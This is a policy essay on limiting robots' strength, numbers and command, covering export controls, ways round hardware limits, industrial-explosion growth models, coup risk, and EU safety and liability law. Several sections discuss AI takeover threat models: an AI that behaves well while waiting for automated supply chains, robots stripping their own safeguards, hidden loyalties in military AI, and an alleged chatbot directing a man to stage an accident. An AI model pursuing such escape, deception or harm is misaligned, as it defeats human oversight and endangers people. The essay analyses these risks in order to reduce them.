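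China has shown that it can slow a robot maker by restricting magnet exports. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. The Express Tribune's *Tesla’s Optimus robots hit by China’s rare earth export curbs* (2025) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said production of the company's humanoid, Optimus, was waiting for the licences. Neowin's *China export restrictions hit Elon Musk's Optimus robots* adds that Beijing wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use, and that Tesla was aiming to build 5,000 robots that year. By Omdia's count, Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. The magnets can't explain the whole shortfall, since Tesla had much other engineering to finish and some of its robots may have stayed in its own factories.

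Export controls on magnets are also imprecise. The same magnets go into cars, wind turbines and headphones, so the exporting country has to ask what each buyer plans to do with them and trust the answer. The controls could make robots scarcer, but they couldn't ensure that the remaining robots were weak or slow.

The United States has similar power over only one robot part, the onboard processor. MERICS finds that China's humanoid makers depend on Nvidia's chips and software, although they are quickly finding domestic suppliers for the rest of the hardware. *Under the skin of America's humanoid robots* (Huang, 2026) describes American robot makers' dependence on Chinese parts. Disney's walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, combined American AI with Unitree parts that moved its neck and legs. Nvidia's own reference design for a humanoid uses a Unitree body, according to The Philadelphia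 Inquirer (2026).

But a robot needs only one or two processors, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exempt small-scale computing from chip controls, partly to protect privacy. A maker that can't get the best onboard chip could also use a slower one and run the robot's planning in a data centre.

The chip and robot supply chains differ most in who could enforce a limit. A few companies in the United States and countries friendly to it control the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. China controls most of the bottlenecks in robotics, but it is subsidising humanoids and has exempted ordinary two-legged robots from its new export rule. The United States could keep robots out of its own market, but it could not impose a worldwide limit on their bodies without China's cooperation.

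### What losing Chinese parts would cost

By Morgan Stanley's estimates, avoiding Chinese suppliers more than doubles the cost of a humanoid robot's parts. The actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China and an average of $58,000 from elsewhere, according to the bank's 2025 figures in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29*. Dir.bg's *Китай затруднява плановете на Илон Мъск за хуманоидния робот Optimus* reports the bank's estimate for all the parts of Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, which is about $46,000 with Chinese components and $131,000 without.

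These figures don't apply to every humanoid. A complete Unitree G1, which is much smaller than Optimus, costs about $16,000, according to Dir.bg. That is less than the bank's estimate for the actuators alone. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the typical cost of parts between $30,000 and $150,000.

Whether the extra $85,000 would stop anyone from buying an Optimus depends on how much work the robot does. If it lasts 10,000 hours, or about five years of single shifts, the parts cost $4.60 an hour with Chinese components and $13.10 without. If it is also half as efficient as a person, as factory humanoids reportedly are, replacing an hour of human work costs twice as much, $9.20 or $26.20. An American warehouse that pays around $20 an hour might buy the robot with Chinese components but not the one without. If robots became as efficient as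 people, even the more expensive one would cost less than the worker, before counting assembly, repairs and electricity.

### Ways round a limit

The easiest way for a maker to get round a hardware limit is to meet it using software. The maker can use firmware to cap a powerful joint's electric current, and therefore its torque, then remove the cap in a later update. It can do the same with top speed. An inspector could prevent this by testing the joint at the highest current it can survive. But engineers often choose a larger motor than they need because it runs cooler and lasts longer, so the test would penalise some careful designs.

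Owners can also add parts. A robot sold with a soft gripper becomes more dangerous when someone bolts on a circular saw, and a bigger battery can raise its weight above a threshold. Exporters could separate parts to avoid China's rule on joints. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* reports that the rule defines an integrated joint as a drive module that works independently and contains parts such as a motor, reducer, encoder and drive. A company that shipped these parts in separate boxes might not need a licence, unless officials treated the boxes as one product.

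Several weak robots can sometimes do the work of a strong one. Four that can each lift 15 kg could carry a 60 kg load together if their software coordinates them well. Weak robots could also do more harm together. If three robots each pressed on someone's chest with 140 newtons, the most that the contact standard allows for one, the total would be 420 newtons. China's rule covers robots that join together into a controlled machine, but it would not cover robots that only carry the same stretcher. Strength doesn't always add up, though, because some objects, such as a small, stuck valve, are too small for four robots to grip at once.

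Open-source designs make a ban on a body shape especially hard to enforce. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the plans for Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a robot whose parts cost less than $5,000. Its builder prints the gearboxes and much of the body in plastic and buys the motors and electronics online. The robot is only 80 centimetres tall and weighs about 16 kg, so the plans would help people evade a ban on humanoids but would be of little use for evading a limit on strength. Gears that can carry an 80 kg robot are much harder to print.

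Finally, companies can move production and sales. After the American restrictions of July 2026, RoboStore, Unitree's main distributor in North America, announced that it would build its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). An origin restriction is meant to move production into the country, but the equivalent response to a strength limit would be to build strong robots in a country without one. Chinese makers also have other customers, and Humanoid Guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers* reports that many see Europe as their main destination.

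Small quantities of robot parts are very hard to stop. Channel 24's *Китай вводит новые экспортные правила, которые повлияют на технологический сектор США* relays a report that Silicon Valley start-ups often bring them home from China in suitcases. If each of a humanoid's 12 leg joints weighed 2 kg, one traveller could carry the whole 24 kg set, but the joints for 10,000 robots would weigh 240 tonnes. Border controls could therefore hold back a mass-market robot even if they did nothing to stop a laboratory from building a few.

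### Small drones: weight classes, identification and geofencing

Governments have regulated small drones by weight for about a decade. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration requires owners to register drones of 250 grams or more, and lighter ones if they use them for work. The European Union's lightest class is for drones under 250 grams that fly no faster than 19 metres per second. The next class is for drones that weigh less than 900 grams or would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head in a crash. The energy limit resembles the contact limits for robots because it caps the harm and leaves the design to the maker.

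Manufacturers responded by designing drones to weigh just under the thresholds. DJI, the largest drone maker, launched a 249-gram folding model in 2019. In Japan, where the threshold was then 200 grams, it sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery. Japan has since lowered its threshold to 100 grams. DJI later offered a larger battery that put one of its sub-250-gram drones over the limit, so an owner could change the drone's legal class in a few seconds by swapping batteries.

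The thresholds probably made many drones lighter, and a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. But they did not make drones less capable. DJI's lightest models now have better cameras and longer range than much heavier ones once had, so the weight limit gives little protection from spying. A weight limit for robots would probably have a similar effect. If strict rules started at 35 kg, makers would offer many robots that weigh 34 kg.

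Remote identification rules require a drone to broadcast its identity and position, and usually its pilot's position, so that police can find whoever is flying it. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. A pilot who wants to hide can switch off the transmitter or build a drone without one. Police also need to know how to receive the signal, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the police forces it contacted knew little about the system. The FAA still receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, although it cannot confirm them all. These reports don't show how much worse the problem would be without the rules.

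A manufacturer can remove a software limit from a huge number of machines without changing their hardware, as DJI did with the geofencing on its drones. For years, the drones refused to take off near major airports and other sensitive sites unless the pilot had permission. Some owners bought modified software to get round this, but most did not. In January 2025, DJI replaced the mandatory zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had done in much of Europe a year earlier. It argued that pilots should be responsible for where they fly, and the FAA had never required geofencing.

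The war in Ukraine is a warning about what such rules can't do. Ukraine alone built more than a million small drones in 2024, many of them from cheap commercial parts, and civilian weight classes had no bearing on how it armed them. (The American restriction of December 2025 on foreign drones, which Egypt Independent compares with the one on robots, depends on origin and is no guide to how performance limits work.)

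### Electric bicycles and scooters

In the European Union, an electric bicycle counts as an ordinary bicycle if its motor has a continuous power of at most 250 watts and stops helping at 25 km/h. A faster one is legally a moped and generally needs insurance and a number plate. Most American states allow assistance up to 20 or 28 miles per hour, depending on the bicycle's class.

The European power limit has become quite loose because it restricts the power a motor can sustain, not its peak. DJI sells a bicycle motor rated at 250 watts that can briefly deliver 1,000. In 2025 Bosch offered an app update that raised the maximum torque of one of its motors from 85 to 100 newton-metres, and the updated bicycles remained legal. A robot law that capped "rated" torque would likewise encourage manufacturers to sell motors that can briefly exceed their rating.

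The speed limit is clearer, but riders can defeat it. Tuning kits alter the signal from the wheel sensor so that the motor registers a lower speed and keeps assisting the rider above the limit. Bosch has built tamper detection into its motors since 2020. France punishes tampering with up to a year in prison and a fine of €30,000, and California has banned the sale of devices that raise a bicycle's speed beyond its legal class. Dutch police test suspicious bicycles on portable rollers. Reliable figures on how many riders tamper are scarce, but these measures suggest that more than a few do.

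Limits work better when a company keeps control of the machines. In 2021, rental companies in Helsinki agreed to lower their scooters' top speed and to stop renting them out on weekend nights. Hospital researchers later found that injuries per ride had roughly halved. The night-time ban probably explains part of the drop, since many injured riders had been drinking. Individual riders could not easily undo the speed limit, because the companies owned the scooters and could check their settings every day.

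Robots are likely to follow the same pattern. A warehouse that leases 200 humanoids has a contract, an insurer and a safety inspector, and gains little from secretly removing a speed cap that also applies to its competitors. A household that owns one robot may be tempted to make it faster, and nobody will come to check its speed.

### What strict limits would cost

A cap that applied to every robot would rule out a lot of useful work. A joint with 200 newton-metres of torque, the level at which China's rule on joints begins, can hold about 20 kg at the end of a one-metre arm, ignoring the arm's own weight. Ordinary factory arms lift much more. Japanese and European companies have about 85 percent of the market for traditional industrial robots, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026), so such a cap would damage one of the strongest industries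 in Japan and Europe. Almost any workable limit would have to exempt robots that stay behind barriers.

Rescue robots would also need an exemption, because a robot that can lift a concrete beam off someone can also crush a person. Fire services could probably get a licence easily, since they are few and already maintain dangerous equipment. Care robots are a harder case. A nursing home could use a weak robot to fetch things and a separate hoist to lift people, and many homes already use hoists. A frail person living alone might have no room for a hoist or nobody to fit the sling, and would lose more than the nursing home if the law banned a robot that could do both.

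Countries that refused to join in limiting robot hardware would gain customers and experience. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese humanoid shipments will reach 446,000 a year by 2030. PBS News quotes an analyst who expects the American ban to have no material effect on China's progress, because China has a large manufacturing base and opportunities in other export markets. A strength limit in the United States or Europe would have the same weakness, and would also stop local companies from building the machines their Chinese competitors sell elsewhere.

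No government is likely to accept a limit on its army's robots while a rival's army keeps developing them. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, China's defence industry is speeding up research into humanoids that can climb and handle objects. Inspectors would also struggle to tell a military humanoid from a civilian one that differs only in software.

Controls can also provoke retaliation. China announced its export rule two weeks after Washington moved to restrict its access to advanced AI chips in foreign data centres, and Channel 24 suggests the rule may have been a response. Sayan Mitra, a robotics professor at the University of Illinois, told CNN that replacing Chinese humanoids with American ones could cost ten times as much, which would hurt university laboratories that study robot safety as well as other buyers.

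### Whom an imperfect limit would stop

Supporters of limits can reply that a rule may still be useful if some people evade it. Smugglers get around chip controls too, but their chips cost more and arrive later. For robots, the delay could be substantial while the industry is young. McKinsey describes a trap in which suppliers won't build dedicated production lines because demand is too low, and demand stays low because the parts are expensive. A limit that kept strong humanoids out of large markets would keep the industry in that trap longer. It would do much less once several countries had built the production lines.

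The reply is most convincing for companies that sell to the public. These companies have factories that inspectors can visit, depend on retailers and insurers, and would lose a lot if a court found they had sold illegal robots. Most of their customers would never modify what they bought. A careless owner or an opportunistic criminal would mostly be limited to the robots on the market.

The argument that hardware limits could be enforced is much less convincing for armies, intelligence services and well-funded laboratories. They can pay $58,000 for a set of actuators, or design their own, and they need far fewer robots than a consumer business does. A skilled hobbyist could also get round a limit, although probably with a small, weak machine.

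A hostile government could be an exception if it planned to hijack other people's robots, as Vermeer and colleagues at RAND fear. Weak motors and gears would limit the harm it could do, even if a few owners had upgraded theirs. If the only limit were in the firmware, the government's hackers could remove it.

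## Would fewer or weaker robots reduce the largest risks from AI?

Some researchers worry that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, or that an AI system could permanently escape human control. Robots matter in both cases because without them, an AI system needs people to build its machines, maintain its computers and fight for it, and those people can refuse. Limits on robots could preserve this dependence on people.

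*The Case for Physical AI Safety* illustrates the human bottleneck with a lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini. According to the suit, Gemini sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an "accident" that would destroy a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. He waited for the truck, gave up and went home. The essay argues that if Gemini had controlled a robot, no human bottleneck would have stopped it. But the allegation is unproven, and a robot might also have waited for a truck that never came, so the case is better evidence that AI can recruit people than that people's reluctance prevents harm. The essay also concedes that today's AI systems could more easily get a person to do a physical task than control a robot, so its argument is about future robots that can do most manual work.

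Governments could preserve the bottleneck by limiting each robot's design (its strength, for example), the total number of robots, the number one person or company may command, or access to the factories that make them. These limits have very different effects once robots can build more robots.

### Robots that build robots

A new factory currently needs people to run it. If robots could do that work, they could also make more robots, and each new factory would make the next one easier to build. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build copies of themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Forethought estimated in 2025 that automated factories using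 today's technology could double about once a year, and that atomic-scale machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. The second estimate is much more speculative because those machines don't exist.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure using 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry uses. He assumed that robots and computer chips did all the work, and that the economy put as much of its output as possible into building more capacity. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. Output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half the output, it doubled every 20 months.

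Binder assumes that AI can already do all the work, so his calculation doesn't predict when an industrial explosion would start. In his simpler model of the transition, the explosion starts slowly. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

More robots could also lead to more capable AI, even if AI learns nothing from having a body. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine the raw materials for chip factories, build the factories and run them. Developers could use the extra chips to train better AI systems, which would design better robots.

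### What a cap on numbers would buy

China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if the number doubled every year and two and a half years if it doubled every three months. The three-month rate is an illustration that falls between Forethought's estimates for today's technology and for atomic-scale machines.

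The table shows how long it would take, under different limits, to get as much work as 100 million full-strength robots could do.

| Limit | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| None, starting from 100,000 robots | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Each robot does half as much work | 11 years | 2.75 years |
| The fleet starts from 10,000 robots | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Factories may make only 1 million robots a year | About 100 years | About 100 years |

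If each robot does half as much work, the world needs 200 million robots instead of 100 million, which takes only one more doubling. Starting with a smaller fleet also adds little delay. A cap on production slows growth much more because it replaces doubling with a steady yearly addition. If robots wore out after ten years, a cap of 1 million a year would hold the fleet at 10 million indefinitely.

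Weaker robots might also be slower at building more robots, which the table leaves out. Binder's results suggest that this effect would be small. A robot that does a tenth of the work for the same price is roughly equivalent to one that costs ten times as much. Binder finds that growth would hardly slow even if both robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of everything the economy has to build.

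This reasoning applies to an economy that is already automated. Early in automation, when robots and machine tools were still scarce, weak robots would cause a longer delay. But excavators, cranes and factory arms would do much of the heavy work, and a limit on robot strength would probably have to exempt them.

A design limit could be more effective if it left robots unable to do some essential job. Binder thinks even this would only postpone the problem. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers.

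### How fast factories could make robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) study how robot production could grow while people still run the factories. They estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months up to 2025, but they distrust this trend because so few humanoids were made and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

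The scarcest parts are precise gear reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes, one of the main types, each year, and a simple humanoid needs six. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry gets any. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, since making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that making chips does.

They also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. Three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million seems plausible. Even at 10 million a year, it would take a decade to make 100 million. Much faster growth would probably require robots to do much of the work.

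Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, according to the same report. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A project of this size is hard to hide, and its workers can strike. If robots did those jobs, the owner would no longer depend on the workers' consent.

The danger of an industrial explosion is therefore a much stronger reason to limit robot production and access to automated robot factories than to limit how strong or fast each robot may be. A licence could, for example, allow a company to automate assembly but require people to approve each new production line.

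### Soldiers who can refuse

A person who wants to seize power by force needs soldiers to obey, and some may refuse. Alt and colleagues argue that military automation would weaken this protection, because a coup could then need the agreement of only a few people at the top, rather than thousands. Rulers have also always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this dependence has helped to keep rulers accountable. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, any state could become like an oil state whose rulers can ignore the population.

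In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought's researchers worried that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally. They also worried that someone who helped build military AI could give it a hidden loyalty, which would only become apparent during the coup.

Armed humanoids are still a long way from making this possible. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* (September 2026) drew on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records. It found military institutions testing humanoids and buying technology to train them, but no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit of the Chinese army. In one study, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault in which six robots and a group of soldiers cleared a building room by room. They expected the necessary equipment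 to be available within five to ten years.

The American start-up Foundation Future Industries is trying to move faster. It sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026, initially to support reconnaissance, according to a Time magazine report relayed by bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*. DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem* reports that the company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said tests with weapons could begin the following year.

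The company has a $24 million Pentagon contract but has deployed only about ten robots, according to *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times. The company's San Francisco plant can make 300 to 500 a year, and Pathak admitted that an earlier goal of 10,000 by the end of 2026 was "pretty ambitious". Experts quoted in the article think large-scale use in war is many years away.

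But a coup would not require humanoids. A researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute told Reuters that robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple reconnaissance and supply missions. Pathak himself doesn't expect humanoids to replace drones. The main advantage of humanoids would be inside buildings, tunnels and ships, where they could also use weapons made for people.

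Limits on strength would help very little against a coup, since even a weak robot could carry a rifle, which weighs around 4 kg. A national cap on the number of robots would also do little if it exempted the army, or if it allowed a million robots when a few thousand were enough to occupy the main government buildings. Limits on who can command robots are much more relevant. A law could divide armed robots among several commanders, require two independent officials to authorise their use inside the country, and let outside experts check their software for hidden loyalties.

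Current Pentagon protocols allow automated systems to attack only after a person approves, and Foundation Future Industries says it will comply. This might stop a robot from attacking the wrong target by itself, but it gives no protection if the person who approves the attack is leading a coup.

### An AI system that no longer needs people

In 2025 RAND also published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases. Its author Michael Vermeer, who also led the study that proposed limits on robots' bodies, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more real concerns than AI doom.

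According to The Sociable, RAND thought that to pose a true threat of extinction in any of these cases, an AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, gain control of important physical systems through their computers, persuade or deceive people, and survive without human maintainers. Robots bear most directly on the last condition, because without them an AI system would depend on the people it killed for maintenance.

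Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system could wait as long as its plan required, because people who lost control of it would probably not regain it. On this view, a shortage of robots would only delay the disaster.

A delay would still help if people used it to shut the system down, which would be easier if the system depended on human technicians. The more serious problem is that people might build the robots voluntarily. An AI system that behaved well and made its owners rich could wait for companies to automate its supply chain. A cap would then have to survive years of pressure from those companies, and perhaps from the AI system itself.

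The number of robots also affects how quickly people could disable them by hand. Suppose 10,000 technicians could each disable 20 robots a day. They would need half a day for 100,000 robots and 500 days for 100 million. This assumes that the robots don't resist and that nobody builds more.

Design limits are less reliable here because capable robots could alter one another. Alt and colleagues warn that an AI system with physical access to its own hardware might remove the safeguards built into it. Small gears and weak motors prevent a bad software update from making a robot stronger, but another robot could replace them with more powerful parts. Keeping robots out of parts factories would make such upgrades harder.

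People must also still be able to do the essential work. Alt and colleagues point out that when a company automates a process, its staff gradually lose the knowledge needed to run or repair it. A cap on robots would preserve less of the bottleneck if nobody at a power station could still operate it by hand. A government could require some power stations, chip plants and water systems to keep enough trained people to run without robots. This would be expensive but would not limit robots elsewhere.

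### Harm through networks and people

AI doesn't need robots to attack computers. Binder reports that days after the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the US government temporarily imposed export controls on it because of its hacking abilities. A capable model could interfere with a hospital or an electricity grid through a network. It could also persuade people to act for it, as the lawsuit against Google alleges. Limits on robots would not prevent any of this.

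People's reluctance to help an AI system do harm protects more when a plan needs more people. Suppose one person in 100 would carry out a harmful errand for an AI system. If the system approached 500 people, the chance that at least one would agree is over 99 percent, though anyone who refused might report it. If a plan instead needed ten particular people, each with an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would agree is about one in 1,000.

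Limiting robots is a weak defense against a single act of sabotage, but a much stronger one against plans that, without robots, would need many people to cooperate for years, such as running an economy or occupying a country. An engineered pandemic falls between the two. A few people might be able to release a pathogen, but RAND concluded that an AI system bent on extinction would have to take further action against isolated groups and survivors. Capping robots might make that last stage harder, but it would not prevent the earlier deaths from the pandemic.

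### Drones, vehicles and factory machines

A limit on humanoids would also not cover a huge number of other machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 manufacturers made about 16 million drones, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Drones are already effective weapons, and factories can increase production quickly. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops and grew to produce more than 2 million first-person-view drones a year, which pilots fly using an onboard camera.

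Humanoids may not be especially important to an industrial explosion either. In Binder's model, the robotic workforce consists mostly of arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on various moving bases. He argues that human hands are useful partly because engineers designed factories for human workers. A new factory could attach tools directly to robot arms.

Today's robots can't maintain themselves. A robot vacuum can't replace an electrical transformer, and a welding arm needs a technician when its cable breaks. These machines lack the ability to do unfamiliar manual work in many places, which developers of general-purpose robots are trying to provide. A cap on general-purpose robots could therefore matter even with millions of simpler machines in use. But it would have to cover wheeled robots with arms and fully automated factories as well as humanoids.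 To reduce the risk of a coup, limits on the command of robots would also have to cover armed drones.

### What happens when a limit lapses

If governments held back robots while AI software kept improving, the eventual change could be more abrupt. Liu (2026) warns in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that once robots can do enough useful work, improvements could spread through software updates faster than public institutions can adjust. He doesn't claim this is already happening, and he expects the cost of equipment, safety certification and workplace redesign to slow the spread.

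Suppose there are 100,000 robots and the number doubles every year for eight years, until better software lets it double every three months. Without a cap on the number of robots, there would be about 26 million when the software arrived and 100 million six months later. If a cap had held the number at 1 million and was lifted when the software arrived, reaching 100 million would take another 20 months. The cap would delay that point by 14 months, but the growth from 1 million to 100 million would take 20 months instead of about five years, leaving less time to retrain workers and write laws.

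If a real cap lapsed, production would probably rise more slowly, because the cap would also have discouraged companies from building factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. A government could also raise the cap a little each year instead of removing it all at once.

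The objection is more convincing against limits on design. If a law allowed 50 million robots but kept them slow or weak, the factories and fleets would already exist when the law lapsed. Makers could remove firmware limits overnight and fit stronger parts over the following months. A rule that let companies build capable robots but made them keep the robots in storage would be even worse. Someone who fears a sudden change should therefore prefer to limit production early.

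### Caps in one country

A country that capped robot production alone would put itself at an economic and military disadvantage. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If economies doubled every year, a rival two years ahead would produce four times as much, including four times as many weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world this way. They suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage, so a country that lost the race to build general AI could still win the race to industrial dominance.

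Binder therefore doubts that a complete ban would last. Even if the United States and China agreed to one, they would have to stop every other country from buying or developing the robots. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he argues that competition makes restraint unstable and that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

This is a good reason to doubt that a permanent cap would hold, but a temporary one might be easier to agree on while few countries could make advanced robots in large numbers. A cap that rose each year would also reduce the reward for leaving the agreement.

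Limits on command don't have the same economic cost. A government that divided control of its armed robots among several commanders could still build as many as its rivals. Its army might react more slowly in an emergency, but dividing control could protect the country from a coup even if no other country did the same.

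## What do rules for the whole machine look like?

A robot that is safe when it folds towels may be dangerous when it carries boiling water, even with the same body and software. Some regulators therefore assess body, software and intended use together. Perlo and colleagues want governments to assess all three before the public may use any robot with advanced AI, and the European Union already does part of this. The approach relies on engineering methods much older than robot foundation models.

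### Safety functions that the AI can't overrule

A safety-rated control function checks a robot's speed, force or distance while it operates. It runs separately from the AI, as a simple circuit or program, and has to meet a stated level of reliability. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions from a to e. Level d, which factory robots have usually had to meet, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Together, 100,000 robots working ten hours a day would run for a million hours each day, so at that limit about one robot a day would lose its protection. Someone would get hurt only if the robot then did something dangerous before anyone noticed the fault.

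Suppose a two-armed robot on wheels is crossing a warehouse at 1 metre per second when a worker walks towards it. A laser scanner on the robot measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. While the path is clear, the scanner sends a signal along two separate wires to a safety controller, where two processors check the signal and compare their results. If the results match, the controller keeps the motors' power switches closed. When the worker comes too close, the signal stops, the switches open and the brakes engage. The AI model can keep sending commands, but the motors have no power. A cut wire or a failed processor also interrupts the signal, so most faults stop the robot.

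The engineers have to calculate how close a person can get before the robot must start to stop. Following safety standards, they assume a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner and controller take 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, the worker covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.2 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres for measurement error, the scanner must trigger the stop when the worker is 1.3 metres away.

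This is much harder for a two-legged robot, because it may fall if it loses power. If it needs two seconds to slow down and settle into a stable crouch, the same calculation gives 4.7 metres. That is longer than many kitchens, so the robot could hardly move while anyone was in the room.

Everything that keeps the robot upright for those two seconds, including the balancing software, also becomes part of the safety function. In Figure's humanoid, that software is a neural network, which nobody can check line by line. A maker relying on testing alone would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that such failures happen less than once in a million hours. That would take 1,000 robots running day and night for four months, and a new version of the network would need a new test.

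### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's main law on robot safety is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires the maker to assess the risks of the whole machine, both in its intended use and in any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker must then remove hazards through design where possible, add protective measures against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. The regulation itself sets no maximum weight or speed for robots. Numerical limits, such as the contact limits for collaborative robots, come from technical standards, which are one way to show compliance.

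Several requirements deal with software. The maker has to set the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change them in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. The machine must record changes to its software, whether legitimate or not. The regulation also has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

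- They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space".
- They must record data on the safety decisions of their software, and the maker must make it possible to keep the data for a year.
- It must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe.
- Where relevant, they must tell operators what they are going to do and why.

The last requirement may be hard to meet for robot models that turn images directly into movements, since they have no written plan to report. Perlo and colleagues ask what it means to "correct" a highly autonomous robot. It could mean that a person can intervene during a movement, or only that the maker can send an update later.

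The regulation requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not create a hazard or make the machine drop what it is holding. A strict reading of these requirements might seem to exclude two-legged robots, but where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the maker only has to come as close as possible. A robot could also make a controlled crouch during an emergency stop, because the rules require the stop to avoid creating additional risks and allow it to trigger protective movements.

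The regulation requires outside assessment for only some machines, so Perlo and colleagues' statement that outside evaluators test whether machines meet its requirements is too broad. The maker of an ordinary robot does its own assessment, declares that the robot complies and attaches the CE mark. An outside assessor, called a notified body, has to examine machine-learning systems that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It does not have to examine the rest of the robot.

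The rule's scope therefore depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation's list of definitions doesn't explain. The term could mean only systems that keep learning after the sale, or it could include any system whose behaviour came from training, even if the maker has since frozen it. A frozen balancing network would need an outside assessment only under the broader reading. The distinction wouldn't matter for a wheeled robot with the laser scanner and switches described above, because stopping it involves no machine learning.

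### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and protection against attacks. AI in a product is high-risk if the law on that type of product requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

Machinery makers were originally due to face these duties directly from August 2027, on top of the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks in Europe, says manufacturers should in principle no longer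 need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk whatever product they are in, and its duties for those uses apply directly from 2 December 2027. Emotion recognition is one of these uses, so a home humanoid that infers its owner's mood from facial expressions could have to meet the Act's requirements as well as those for machinery.

Unless the Commission acts early, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the new AI requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers in May that they must base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards (European standards they can use to show compliance) are available. To avoid liability, they must also consider the state of science and technology.

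The two conditions for high-risk AI could require an outside assessor to check the network that keeps a robot upright but let the maker assess the model that chooses the temperature of a bath. Under the amendment, AI used only for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The bath model seems to be a safety component, because a mistake could scald someone. But it doesn't perform a protective function, so the Machinery Regulation doesn't seem to require an outside assessment of it. If nothing else in the robot requires one, the model is not high-risk.

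### Who pays when an approved robot hurts someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

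The directive suits robots that change after sale. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that appeared after it sold the product, but it can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The company that developed the robot's AI model can also be liable, as the maker of a component. A court judging whether a robot is defective must consider the effects of the robot's ability to keep learning.

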